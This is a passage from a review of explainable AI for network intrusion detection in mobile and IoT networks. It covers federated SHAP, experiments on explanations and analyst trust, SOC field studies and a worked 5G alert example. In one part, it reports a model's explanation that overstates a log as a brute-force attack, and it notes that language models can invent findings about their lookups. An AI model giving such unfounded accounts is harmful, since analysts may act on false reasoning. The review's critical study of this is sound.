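Here $w_k$ is the set of parameters from participant $k$, $n_k$ is its number of training flows, and $n$ is the total number of training flows. The server sends the combined model back to the participants, and the cycle repeats.

A mobile operator already carries its customers' traffic and can compute flow features from it, so it may not need federated learning inside its own network. Federated learning would be more useful to several operators, or to factories with private 5G networks, that want a joint detector but will not share traffic records.

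SHAP is hard to use with federated learning because the server has the finished model but no traffic to use as background data. If the participants sent samples of their traffic, they would give up the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect.

*Federated Learning of Explainable AI(FedXAI) for deep learning-based intrusion detection* (2025) describes how a server without access to participants' data can explain a shared neural network that detects IoT botnets. Each participant computes SHAP values for its local model on its own data. The server then securely combines these values to approximate an explanation of the shared model. The combined values were close to those the server would have computed with access to all the traffic.

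This result is useful to an engineer who wants to know which features the shared model relies on. It is less useful to an analyst, because the combined values describe the model's general behaviour, not why one flow raised an alert. Combined values can also hide differences between participants, because an average over sensors and gateways describes neither. Pooling all the traffic on the server would mix the devices in the same way, so a close match with the pooled result does not rule out this problem.

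The participant that raised an alert can explain it by running SHAP on the shared model with its own background data, then send only the result to the SOC. The traffic stays where it is, and SHAP compares the alert with normal behaviour at that site. However, analysts in the SOC could not recompute the explanation to check it.

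## Do explanations raise trust or improve decisions in controlled experiments?

Explanations do not reliably raise trust or improve decisions. In an experiment with 139 people who knew about security, those who saw explanations trusted the AI less and decided no better. In a smaller experiment, analysts and students made better decisions with some kinds of explanation than with others, but everyone saw an explanation, so the experiment could not test whether explanations are better than none. The experiments come from ordinary security work and other fields, and none was designed around a mobile network.

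### Few papers test explanations on people

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory went through 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 126 (0.7 percent) had validated their methods with people. *Position* (2026) reports that, in a different collection of papers, 11 percent included user studies and 56 percent claimed to check whether explanations were faithful to the model. That survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Both counts cover explainable AI in general rather than intrusion detection.

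Varol and Karakaya reviewed 48 studies of IoT intrusion detection. Of the 44 that produced explanations, 10 checked them and 34 did not. They counted technical checks, such as fidelity or a comparison between two methods, as well as tests with people. This conflicts with a scoring formula elsewhere in their review, which gives credit only for "expert or human validation". At most ten studies therefore tested explanations with people, and probably fewer, since they describe human and expert assessments as limited.

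Some of the studies with people are also very small. For ExAI5G, Sheikhi and colleagues asked two experts to rate 20 explanations. Neither expert had to decide what to do about an alert, so the ratings cannot show whether the explanations would improve decisions.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Suppose a tool advises analysts on whether each of 100 alerts is an attack, and its advice is correct for 80 and wrong for 20. Analysts can err by following wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice. The table shows five imaginary groups of analysts.

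| Group | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | All advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Explanations expose errors | 60 | 2 | 62 | 78 |
| Explanations cause needless doubt | 52 | 10 | 62 | 62 |
| Explanations cause general doubt | 52 | 2 | 54 | 70 |
| Explanations persuade | 76 | 18 | 94 | 78 |

Calibrated trust requires analysts to know which advice to doubt. Two groups followed the advice 62 times out of 100, less often than the group without explanations. One of them made 78 correct decisions and the other 62. If trust fell equally in both, their questionnaire scores would be similar, although lower trust helped the first group and hurt the second.

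Counting correct decisions can mislead as well. The group that followed almost everything did as well as the group that noticed the tool's errors, because the tool was usually right. If $q$ is the share of advice that is right, $h$ the share of right advice that people follow and $w$ the share of wrong advice that they follow, then

$$\text{accuracy} = q\,h + (1-q)(1-w)$$

With $q$ at 0.8, a group that followed every piece of advice would score 80 percent, more than any group in the table. When a tool is usually right, participants in an experiment can therefore score well just by following its advice.

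On a live network, each alert is advice to the analyst that a flow is an attack, and most of that advice can be wrong. In the imaginary network with 10 million flows a day, only 100 of the 3,961 alerts are real. If both groups behaved the same way there, the persuaded group would act on 95 attacks and 3,475 false alerts, while the group that noticed errors would act on 75 attacks and 386 false alerts. The persuaded group would catch 20 more attacks but make 3,089 more mistaken responses, or about 154 for each extra attack. That might be acceptable if the response is a closer look, but hardly if it is disconnecting a device.

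An experiment can distinguish following wrong advice from rejecting correct advice only if the researchers know which advice was correct and record what people did with it. Many studies report only overall accuracy or a trust rating.

### People who know security

The most direct test is *You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026), by the group that interviewed security experts about AI tools. In the experiment, 139 people with knowledge of cybersecurity used an AI to help them decide about blocking malicious internet domains. The researchers compared different people working under different conditions, measuring trust, usability, perceived workload and performance.

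Participants who had worked with explanations reported lower trust and performed no better at the task. They did not find the work more demanding, which somewhat eases the concern that explanations would overload an analyst.

Roch and colleagues draw two possible reasons from participants' comments. People with security knowledge seem to apply their own criteria, and seeing where the AI draws the line between malicious and harmless may create ambiguity and so mistrust. For example, an explanation might show that the AI would block a domain mainly because it was registered three days ago. A person who cares more about who registered it will disagree with the reasoning, even if the verdict is right. If the explanation also shows that the verdict would have changed had the domain been one day older, the AI's certainty looks arbitrary.

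Trust can fall while performance stays the same for several reasons. People may have distrusted the AI but followed it anyway, as the paper's title suggests, since trust does not determine reliance. They may also have doubted all the advice more, like the fourth group in the table, which rejected eight more wrong recommendations and eight more right ones and ended with the same 70 correct decisions.

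The experiment also had limited power to detect a small improvement. Even if exactly half of the 139 participants saw explanations, a simple comparison would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The experiment is still the strongest available evidence on security staff, because the participants knew the field and the task was a real security decision.

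Whether to block a domain is also easier to judge than whether an alert on 5G traffic is correct. People with security training have their own criteria for domain names, but few would have any for the gap between PFCP messages. They might therefore disagree less with an explanation based on that gap, and also scrutinize it less.

People without that training reacted differently. *Explain, Don't Just Warn!* (2025) describes PhishXplain, a program that explains why a website looks like phishing, an attempt to steal passwords with a fake page. It marks the suspicious parts on a screenshot and describes them in text generated by the language model Llama 3.2. Over a month, it produced warnings for 94 percent of 7,091 live phishing sites, and 96 percent of those warnings were correct. The researchers then divided 150 ordinary users into two groups. Those who saw the explained warnings judged sites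 more accurately and trusted the warnings more, and people with little security skill gained the most.

The difference from the domain-blocking result makes sense because beginners have no criteria to set against the explanation and can learn from it what a fake page looks like. The warnings in the field test were also nearly always correct, so people who came to trust them more would usually have been right. Trusting an alert from a tool with a precision of 2.5 percent would usually be a mistake. If the pattern holds for alerts, explanations may help new tier 1 analysts more than experienced ones, but nobody has tested this on network alerts from a mobile operator.

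In a smaller study for a master's thesis, *Explaining trust and acceptance of AI in digital security*, Haesen (2025) randomly assigned 52 people to a scenario about a phishing tool with or without explanations. The results were evidence against the idea that explanations always raise trust. But with about 26 people in each group, the study could have detected only a large difference, and reacting to a scenario is quite different from relying on a tool at work.

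### Four ways to explain the same alert

Analysts took part in a laboratory test by Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*. The 24 participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each handled 16 simulated alerts on a prototype dashboard and classified them as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. An AI made a recommendation for every alert, and its explanation came in one of four styles, with four alerts for each style:

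- A confidence display used bars and colours to show how likely the AI thought a threat was.
- A written reason gave an observation, the reasoning and a conclusion in two or three sentences.
- A counterfactual stated what would have changed the recommendation, sometimes with sliders for trying out other values.
- A hybrid showed the confidence bar, with a written reason that the participant could open.

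| | Confidence | Written reason | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Perceived workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Self-rated trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Judgements changed after the explanation | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Participants were right more often with counterfactual and hybrid explanations than with the other two styles, and needed only a little more time. But the 4.5-second difference between the slowest and fastest styles would add up to about five hours over 3,961 alerts, and participants found counterfactuals by far the most tiring.

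Every participant received an explanation, so the experiment can rank the four styles but cannot show that any of them is better than a recommendation alone. The confidence display is the closest to a baseline, but it is also an explanation, and a poor explanation could be worse than none.

The percentage for each style comes from only 96 decisions (24 people times four alerts), and the four percentages correspond to about 62, 68, 75 and 79 correct decisions. The gap between written reasons and counterfactuals is therefore seven decisions, which chance could easily produce, although Rajhans reports it as statistically significant. The test across the four styles gave an F of 18.42. F compares the differences between the styles with the leftover variation between individual scores, and anything above about 2.7 would count as significant here. But each score is coarse because it comes from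 four right-or-wrong decisions, and if those decisions were independent, these averages would give an F of about 2.9. An F of 18.42 would be possible only if the participants scored unusually alike or the study used a finer measure of accuracy than the one in the paper.

Rajhans rotated the order of the styles, which guards against practice effects, but does not say whether every alert appeared with every style. If the hybrid happened to appear with easier alerts, that would make it look better.

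The recommendations came from a fixed template, which kept the AI's logic the same for everyone. This is sensible for a comparison of explanation styles, but it makes the counterfactuals unusually simple. In one, the AI would have given the alert a lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats, which an analyst can check in seconds. Counterfactuals for real detectors can be far longer and can describe impossible network flows. We can infer little from the success of the simple version about how analysts would cope with those.

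Rajhans also does not report how often the AI's recommendations were right. If they were right 82 percent of the time, participants could have reached 82 percent accuracy by agreeing with every one. Half of the participants were students, and the paper does not report the 12 analysts' accuracy separately. Rajhans calls the findings preliminary because of the small sample. Rajhans manages software engineering at Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor with an interest in the success of AI assistants for analysts.

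The paper's "trust calibration" measure is a questionnaire on which participants rated their own trust. The hybrid's score of 77.9 means that they trusted it more than the others, but does not show that they trusted it when it was right and doubted it when it was wrong.

The changes of mind come closer to measuring calibration, because the dashboard recorded each participant's judgement before and after reading the explanation. Rajhans describes the 23 percent for the hybrid as justified reversals, but the paper's definition counts every change, including changes from right to wrong. If all of the 23 percent corrected a mistake, participants were right 59 percent of the time before reading the explanation. If only half did, they were right 82 percent of the time both before and after, so the explanations did not improve their accuracy. The logs should show how many changes were corrections.

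Beginners sometimes accepted the written reasons without questioning them. Rajhans nevertheless recommends written reasons as the main style for junior analysts, followed by counterfactuals, and confidence with counterfactuals for senior analysts. Showing counterfactuals before written reasons might be safer for beginners who tend to believe fluent text. Other recommendations are more convincing, such as telling analysts when the training data contained no device of the type that raised the alert. Analysts at a mobile operator with thousands of kinds of IoT device would often need that message.

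### When an explanation makes wrong advice more convincing

A person can be wrong about an alert before the AI gives any advice, and then agree with the AI's mistake without having been influenced by it. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, separate these cases by comparing a person's first judgement with the final one. The four combinations that matter for an analyst look like this:

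| First judgement | AI's advice | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The AI talked the analyst into a mistake |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The AI corrected the analyst |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The analyst resisted wrong advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The analyst rejected right advice |

Matschak and colleagues call a harmful change of mind a negative consultation and a helpful one a positive consultation. They count the other two combinations as no consultation because the advice did not change the decision. In a SOC, this grouping hides attacks that analysts miss because they reject correct advice.

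In their online experiment, 200 people sorted items into price classes with an AI's help. Some of them also saw feature-based explanations of the kind that SHAP and LIME produce. The explanations had two opposing effects on the harmful changes of mind. They made the AI seem more transparent, which by itself went with fewer such changes. But people who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both of those went with more harmful changes. The total effect is the sum of the two:

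$$\text{total} = \text{direct} + a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2$$

Here $a_1$ is how much explanations raise trust in the AI's competence, and $b_1$ is how many more harmful changes are associated with each additional point of trust. The terms $a_2$ and $b_2$ are the same quantities for responsibility. As an invented example, suppose explanations directly prevent 6 harmful changes in every 100 cases. If they also raise trust by half a point, and each point brings 8 more harmful changes, that adds 4. If responsibility adds another 3, the net result is one more harmful change per 100 cases than without explanations.

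Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects on the helpful changes, so any extra confidence from the explanations did not lead people to accept more corrections.

The researchers assigned the explanations but could only measure trust and the sense of responsibility. People who trust an AI more may differ from others in ways that also make them follow wrong advice. It is plausible that trust causes the harm, but the experiment gives weaker evidence for this than for the effect of explanations on trust.

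Price classes differ greatly from network alerts, but the conditions that Matschak and colleagues describe are common in a SOC. People make many similar decisions, each with little personal risk, and rarely learn whether they were right. They argue that people in that situation tend to save effort by judging the tool as a whole instead of each recommendation. A tier 1 analyst with 300 alerts waiting has the same incentive. Responsibility may work differently in a SOC, because analysts, unlike online participants, have to justify their decisions to managers.

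In a master's thesis, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, Yao (2026) found that a static SHAP display neither helped nor harmed people judging whether texts were misinformation. The display marked the words that had influenced the AI. When the AI was wrong, about 61 percent of final judgements agreed with it, whether people saw the SHAP display or only the prediction. SHAP is also the usual explanation method for IoT detectors, so the experiment is worth repeating with analysts judging intrusion alerts.

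### What a trust questionnaire measures

*ContextBuddy* (2025) used such a questionnaire. Participants classified intrusion alerts with the help of an AI and its explanations, then rated eight statements from 1 to 7, including "I am confident in the AI", "The AI is reliable" and "I am wary of the AI". The researchers sensibly told them to rate the AI in this task, not AI in general.

Two people could still give identical answers after behaving in opposite ways. One might have followed the AI on every alert, including those where it was wrong, while the other might have caught all its mistakes and come to value it for the rest. The statements don't cover which advice they followed, so interpreting the ratings requires comparing them with each person's decisions on the alerts where the AI was wrong.

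In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) varied the explanations given by an assistant that taught chess concepts. Most explanations made people more satisfied, whatever their quality or correctness. Shymanski and colleagues criticize most studies for comparing a new kind of explanation only with no explanation, since almost any explanation would do better. They want researchers to test whether people can act on an explanation and perform better afterwards.

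An experiment on alerts could therefore include a group that sees a fake explanation, such as feature shares taken from a different alert. If analysts rate it as highly as the real one, their ratings reflect the presence of a chart rather than what it shows. Sheikhi and colleagues' survey would have benefited from the same control. Satisfaction does not always rise with trust, and the lower trust in the domain-blocking experiment suggests that a bad explanation is less likely to satisfy people who know the subject than it is to satisfy chess learners.

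### Confidence displays

The experiment on four explanation styles gives little support for showing analysts only a detector's score, although the score is the easiest thing to show. Hung's close look at one false alert suggested that the score's distance from the threshold could be more useful than a list of features. In the experiment, however, participants made the fewest correct decisions with the confidence display, and 42 percent said that they "glanced but rarely inspected details". They may have needed to know what to do at a given level of confidence.

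Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose a display that answers this question. Escalating an alert is worthwhile when the expected harm of ignoring it exceeds the expected cost of looking. If $p$ is the probability that the alert is real, and $C_{FN}$ and $C_{FP}$ are again the costs of a missed attack and a false alarm, an analyst should escalate when

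$$p\,C_{FN} \ge (1-p)\,C_{FP}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold for investigating an alert is a 1/11, or about 9 percent, probability of attack. Most people would close an alert with a score of 15 percent, even though it is above the threshold. Showing the threshold next to the score would make this clear.

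Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the idea in a simulation without human participants. Two models scored flows from UNSW-NB15, a general intrusion dataset, and three fixed rules simulated the analyst. One rule escalated every alert with a score of at least 0.5. Another, meant to represent an analyst who misreads a confidence display, escalated only alerts scoring at least 0.7. The proposed display used the 9 percent threshold and calibrated scores, adjusted so that about 30 percent of alerts marked 30 percent are real.

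The rule with the 0.7 threshold missed more attacks, and the proposed rule reduced the weighted cost of mistakes by orders of magnitude. Much of this follows from the set-up, because raising a threshold on the same scores can never reduce the number of missed attacks, and a threshold chosen to minimise a cost will usually do well on that cost. The simulation shows how much the choice of rule matters if analysts obey it. Only an experiment with people can show whether real analysts would demand 70 percent confidence or accept advice to investigate at 15 percent, and Chowdhury and Tanvir have so far only outlined one.

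They also added a safety rule that escalates alerts with scores between 45 and 55 percent, where the model is least certain. The 9 percent threshold already escalates those alerts, so the rule never changes a decision in their test. It would matter only if false alarms were nearly as harmful as missed attacks, or more harmful.

A calibrated score is correct only for the mix of traffic used to calibrate it. Suppose an engineer calibrates a detector on 5G-NIDD, where 61 percent of flows are attacks, and a mobile operator then runs it on a network where 1 flow in 100,000 is malicious. If attacks and harmless traffic otherwise look the same in both places, the odds that a flow is an attack shrink in proportion:

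$$\text{odds}_{\text{live}} = \text{odds}_{\text{test}} \times \frac{0.00001/0.99999}{0.61/0.39}$$

An alert displayed with 99 percent confidence has a 99 percent chance of being real on the test data, but only about a 0.06 percent chance on the live network. An analyst who believed the display would be wrong about nearly every such alert. Most real attacks would score much closer to 100 percent, but a display that rounds to whole numbers would show them all as the same.

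The mobile operator can correct the scores if it has a reasonable estimate of how common attacks are on its network. Most alerts would then have low scores, which might discourage analysts, but they could at least compare the scores with the threshold.

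## Do analysts use explanations in their daily work?

Judging by the few studies of real security teams, analysts seldom open feature scores while they work through alerts. They look for evidence they can check, information about what is normal on their own network, and a next step. The teams studied were in companies, universities and banks. Nobody seems to have published a study of a mobile operator's own staff using explanations of intrusion alerts, so any conclusion about those staff is drawn from other security work.

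### Four explanations in 79 days

Software logs provide the most direct record of whether analysts use explanations. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes a deployment with 11 analysts who took turns handling incidents at a large company. A classifier labelled PDF files and macros (small programs inside documents) as malicious, benign or uncertain. The researchers, from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, added a display of the ten features with the largest SHAP values, with red bars for features that pointed to malware and green bars for those that pointed away from it.

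Researchers logged the analysts' clicks for 36 days before and 43 days after a more readable explanation display replaced the old one. The classifier set off 2,834 alerts in that time, and the analysts promoted 17 of them to "events" for deeper investigation. Because the study compares two displays, it cannot show how having an explanation differs from having none.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
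| Promoted events | 9 | 8 |
| Events where an analyst opened the explanation | 2 | 2 |
| Average time those events stayed open | 85 minutes | 724 minutes |

The 724 minutes come from two events, one of which stayed open for almost a day, so the times cannot be used to judge the display. The researchers also sent the analysts a 16-item questionnaire about trust and satisfaction, and one person answered.

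With only 2 explanations opened in 8 events, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 65 percent (at 95 percent confidence), so the new display could have tripled the use of explanations or nearly ended it. Nyre-Yu and colleagues also report openings only for the 17 promoted events, not for the 2,817 alerts that analysts did not promote, although sorting out harmless alerts is most of a tier 1 analyst's work. The data do rule out a large success, because if analysts had come to open the explanation for nine events in ten, a result as low as two in eight would almost never happen.

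Nyre-Yu and colleagues give three reasons for the low use of the explanations. The classifier's verdict appeared in the incident tracking system, where analysts did most of their work, but the explanation was in a collapsible menu in another program. Some analysts missed the researchers' training day and later gave that as their reason for not using the display. Analysts also had better evidence elsewhere, including the file itself and summaries that colleagues had designed with their feedback. Several detectors examined each file and often contradicted one another, so working out the reasoning of one was rarely the quickest way to a decision.

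The third reason is that the analysts already trusted the classifier. They agreed with it on 15 of the 16 events where it gave a definite verdict. But if the classifier was usually right, analysts who ignored it and investigated every file themselves would also agree with it that often. The study cannot separate the three reasons. Moving the same display into the main system would at least test whether its location was the problem.

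### What model maintainers wanted

The researchers then interviewed three people who maintained the classifier, and they had more use for explanations. The main maintainer retrained the model every week or month, which meant finding wrong predictions, working out what each file really was, and deciding whether to add it to the training data. An explanation can help by suggesting a new feature or leading to similar past cases. It can also expose shortcut features, which an analyst handling an alert cannot fix.

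All three said that the display gave no figure for the model's confidence, which made verdicts hard to judge. They also wanted totals for and against a verdict, because the display showed only ten of the model's hundreds of features. For example, if the ten largest shares add up to 1.9 towards "malicious" and the hundreds of small ones add up to 1.7 towards "benign", the file is only 0.2 over the threshold, but the analyst sees a chart full of red bars.

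The maintainers also asked for definitions of the features, since some names could mean several things. They wanted the display to show what in the file had triggered a feature, especially for analysts. An analyst who read that a PDF's keywords looked suspicious had to open the PDF in another program and search for the keywords.

The interviews also showed that the main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, while the analysts mostly agreed with the model. If analysts accept a wrong verdict from the model without checking it, and a maintainer then treats their decision as the truth, the mistake enters the training data as confirmed. Nyre-Yu and colleagues do not report that this happened, and maintainers sometimes repeated the analysis, which would catch some of these errors.

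### Evidence before feature scores

In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) asked a much larger group what they wanted, surveying 248 SOC analysts and interviewing 24 (nine in tier 1, eleven in tier 2 and four in tier 3). Participants saw mock dashboards with feature attributions, confidence scores and attack timelines. The paper reports almost none of the survey's percentages, so its findings rest mainly on the interviews. The researchers also recruited partly by asking people to pass on the invitation, which tends to reach well-connected analysts.

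Tier 1 analysts wanted a short summary, any known signs of an attack, and the next step. One said that "diving into deep algorithm explanations slows me down". Tier 2 analysts wanted an account that connected several alerts into one incident, and tier 3 analysts were the most interested in the model itself. Analysts at every level asked for context. One complained that a popular detection product lacked information about the organisation, such as how valuable a machine is or what its user normally does. A manager who saw a confidence of 92 percent wanted to know which logs or past incidents it was based on.

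Few analysts mentioned using feature graphs or uncertainty figures during triage. Maintainers put confidence first, but they have a different job. A confidence figure helps a maintainer pick out cases for retraining, whereas an analyst still needs to know which log to open. Some analysts did value feature scores later, for a deeper investigation or for explaining a risk to someone else.

One study collected opinions about pictures of dashboards, and people are often wrong about what they would use. The logs from the Sandia deployment record actual behaviour but cover very few cases. Both studies suggest that analysts make little use of feature scores during triage, which is more believable than if only one had found it.

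### Trusting an explanation that is partly wrong

Rastogi and colleagues also found that participants would accept less accurate output if its explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. This willingness could help a tool get adopted, but it is a risk for the network the tool protects.

One analyst reasoned that extra information that was 60 percent accurate would save time about 60 percent of the time, and that experience would show when to rely on it. If a right explanation saves $s$ minutes, a wrong one wastes $c$ minutes, and a share $p$ of them are right, the average saving per alert is

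$$p\,s - (1-p)\,c$$

If an explanation is right 60 percent of the time and saves two minutes when right, it must waste less than three minutes when wrong to save time overall. Leading an analyst to dismiss an alert about a real attack does far more harm than wasting three minutes. Experience may not help analysts avoid such mistakes much either, since they rarely learn of them.

Rastogi and colleagues give an example of how easily a model's explanation can go beyond the evidence. Their log has three entries, which show a failed login, a user switching to the administrator account, and a connection to an outside address. In the model's explanation, these become a brute-force attack, which means trying many passwords, although the log contains only one failed attempt. The explanation also labels the activity with a standard code for the Windows command shell, although the log comes from a Unix-like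 system. The order of events makes sense, so a hurried analyst would probably accept the explanation.

The paper's best-known idea is a curve on which trust rises with the amount of explanation, reaches a peak and then falls as detail becomes overwhelming. Nobody measured this curve. The researchers coded statements from the interviews by how much explanation they concerned and how much trust they expressed, and then averaged the scores. In the 20 statements that they print, trust only rises:

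| Detail of explanation | Statements | Trust scores (out of 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 4–5 | 4.8 |
| Medium | 10 | 6–7 | 6.5 |
| High | 6 | 8–9 | 8.3 |

The fall in the curve may appear in statements omitted for lack of space. The coding is also debatable, since several statements classed as high detail praise clear next steps, which can be very short. Analysts did say they skip long explanations, so a peak is plausible, but designers cannot tell from the curve where it lies.

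Rastogi and colleagues built a design called CORTEX that opens with a summary and shows more detail on request. In a simulated SOC with ten alerts, it cut the average handling time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes, though they do not report the number of participants. At 3.3 minutes per alert, the imaginary mobile operator with 3,961 alerts a day would still need 218 hours of work each day. CORTEX users also matched their trust to the model's confidence 82 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the basic display, but this is calibrated trust only if the model's confidence is accurate.

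### Unused tools in a bank

In *We Really Need the Help of AI*, Slavova and Zhauniarovich (2025) examined why staff in the cybersecurity department of a large international financial organisation made little use of their AI tools. They interviewed six analysts, six data scientists and three leaders. Participants said that SHAP plots could be too complex and take analysts too long to read. One analyst preferred to check the logs personally because it was unclear how the models worked.

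Some obstacles had nothing to do with explanations. Data scientists had built models that raised too many false alerts, analysts had little say in some projects, and many feared for their jobs. But analysts who knew how a model worked were less annoyed by a sudden jump in its alerts, because they could guess the cause.

One data scientist suspected that analysts were sometimes afraid to admit they were not using all the models. The analysts spoke more openly in small talk than in meetings with managers. A mobile operator that asks its analysts in a meeting whether they use explanations could therefore get a misleading answer, and should check the logs.

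Slavova and Zhauniarovich suggest a simpler display, with a few feature names and colour-coded importance scores. The Sandia display was already similar, and analysts seldom opened it. Simplifying the chart may not be enough if analysts want a different kind of information. The interviews cover one organisation, and four of the six analysts had used machine learning or worked on machine learning projects, so the sample probably over-represents people who like AI.

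Explanations can also create work. Singh and Mulgund (2025) interviewed twelve security professionals for *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity* and coined the term "explanation load" for the effort of reading and verifying a machine's reasons. A news story from their university, the University at Buffalo, *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, gives the number of interviews as 32, but it ends with a note that AI wrote it and a staff member edited it, so the researchers' abstract is the safer source. In *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams*, Sivesind (2026) reports that a survey of 856 security professionals by the certification body ISC2 also found effort moving towards checking AI output. Participants in Roch and colleagues' domain-blocking experiment felt no such strain, but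 they had one task and no queue of other alerts.

Singh and Mulgund also describe trust as a cycle of deference and scepticism, and say that people decide whether to override an AI partly by how well they could defend the decision later. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) found that participants in a simulated SOC who received a misleading recommendation early kept overriding the tool after it improved. This evidence is weak because the paper doesn't report how many people took part, and not all of them were analysts.

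### An assistant that analysts did use

Analysts in the SOC of a large university took up a different kind of help. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) report on 14 months of fieldwork there, during which two doctoral students worked as tier 1 analysts. The researchers built an assistant around a language model that looks up the evidence for an alert in the SOC's systems and drafts the closing report, but produces no feature scores. Six other analysts used it on 108 tickets, and three of them handled 100 of these.

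At first, the assistant reported its findings in text, and analysts used it on three tickets in over four weeks. The researchers then made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, and analysts used it on 105 tickets in the next nine weeks. The researchers reason that a language model can invent a sentence about a lookup but cannot fake the screenshot, so analysts could check a finding without repeating the work. Analysts were also getting used to the tool, so the screenshots may not account for the whole increase.

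| Part of the assistant's draft | Tickets where the analyst kept it |
|---|---|
| Text, in whole or in part | 98 (91%) |
| Recommended action | 74 (69%) |
| Verdict | 72 (67%) |

Analysts took the evidence much more readily than the judgement. They asked for more evidence on six tickets and for an explanation on only one, but the interface already showed every step of the assistant's reasoning, so they had less need to ask for one.

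Analysts settled many of the disagreements using local knowledge. The assistant was uncertain about 40 tickets, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Of those 26, 15 involved a service that makes a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often run this service, but the assistant lacked that information. Banstola and colleagues did not have the analysts' verdicts independently checked, so the figures cannot show whether any of the 26 were real attacks.

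*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experience over six months at a multinational company. The researchers' first tool for writing log searches relied mostly on examples from a vendor's website and filled in generic or invented values. Analysts used it more after they could paste in the log from an alert and add examples from their own cases. Two researchers worked on both studies, so the findings are not fully independent.

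*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a field study of 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4, an older language model, over ten months. About 31 percent of the queries were about what commands meant, and 22 percent were about writing or editing text. These analysts mostly wanted help with interpreting evidence and writing.

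### Security staff and network staff

The engineers who keep a mobile operator's network running are often in a separate team from the SOC. The same alert may need both teams, because a flood of session deletions, for example, could be an attack or a fault in the core.

According to *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026), an explanation for network staff should identify the settings to adjust, such as power or routing, and the cell, device or time window affected. A general ranking of features cannot show why one cell is performing poorly. *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who sees software send traffic down a path that looks congested and has to decide whether to overrule the software.

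| Reader | Decision | Most useful information |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Close the alert, escalate it or respond | Evidence to check, normal behaviour, related alerts, next step |
| Network engineer | Repair a fault, change a setting or do nothing | Affected cell or function, recent changes, settings that would help |
| Model maintainer | Retrain the detector or leave it | Confidence, all feature scores, definitions, similar cases |

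The engineer's row is based on the judgement of technical researchers, since neither paper reports asking engineers. Explanation research on mobile networks has mostly tested software. For example, Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani review a study in which Terra and colleagues used causal inference tools to check explanations of broken service agreements.

### One alert, written twice

Suppose a program posing as an SMF starts deleting customers' data sessions at 03:10. A detector that counts PFCP messages gives the traffic an anomaly score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for normal traffic. A feature list would look like this:

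| Feature | Value | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Session deletion requests per minute | 212 | +0.41 |
| Mean gap between requests | 0.28 s | +0.22 |
| Session creation requests per minute | 3 | +0.14 |
| All requests per minute | 215 | +0.08 |
| Other features | | +0.04 |

An engineer who knows the 5G core would see the problem in the first row. Most analysts would have to look up what the message does, whether 212 is unusual and who sent the requests. An alert closer to what analysts asked for would answer those questions:

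| Question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | At 03:10, one UPF received 212 requests to delete sessions in a minute. At this hour it usually receives 4 to 9. | Detector and the last 30 nights of traffic |
| What is the evidence? | All 212 came from one address that is not on the list of SMFs. The known SMF's log shows no deletions at that time. | Packet records, SMF list, SMF log |
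| Who is affected? | 198 of the sessions belonged to one utility's smart meters. | Customer records |
| Could it be harmless? | No maintenance is scheduled, but a backup SMF missing from the list could look the same. | Maintenance calendar |
| What next? | Ask the core engineer on duty whether a backup SMF has taken over. If not, block the address. | Response plan |

Only the first row depends on the detector. A better attribution method would not supply the other rows, because the software has to fetch them from other systems, several of which probably belong to the network team. The university's assistant did similar lookups, so these are feasible, but a mobile operator would have to connect the systems and keep the list of SMFs current.

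If a backup SMF did take over that night and began clearing out old sessions, the second version would be more persuasive than the feature list and just as wrong. Blocking the address would then cut the working SMF off from the UPF and stop new sessions. This is why the alert recommends calling the engineer first and states its uncertainty clearly. Malamas and Koutras found that participants accepted advice more readily when it was worded assertively, so deleting the "could" might be enough to make an analyst skip the call.

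The feature list still belongs in the record, one click away. A maintainer who learns the next morning that a backup SMF caused the alert will need the list to decide how to retrain the detector.
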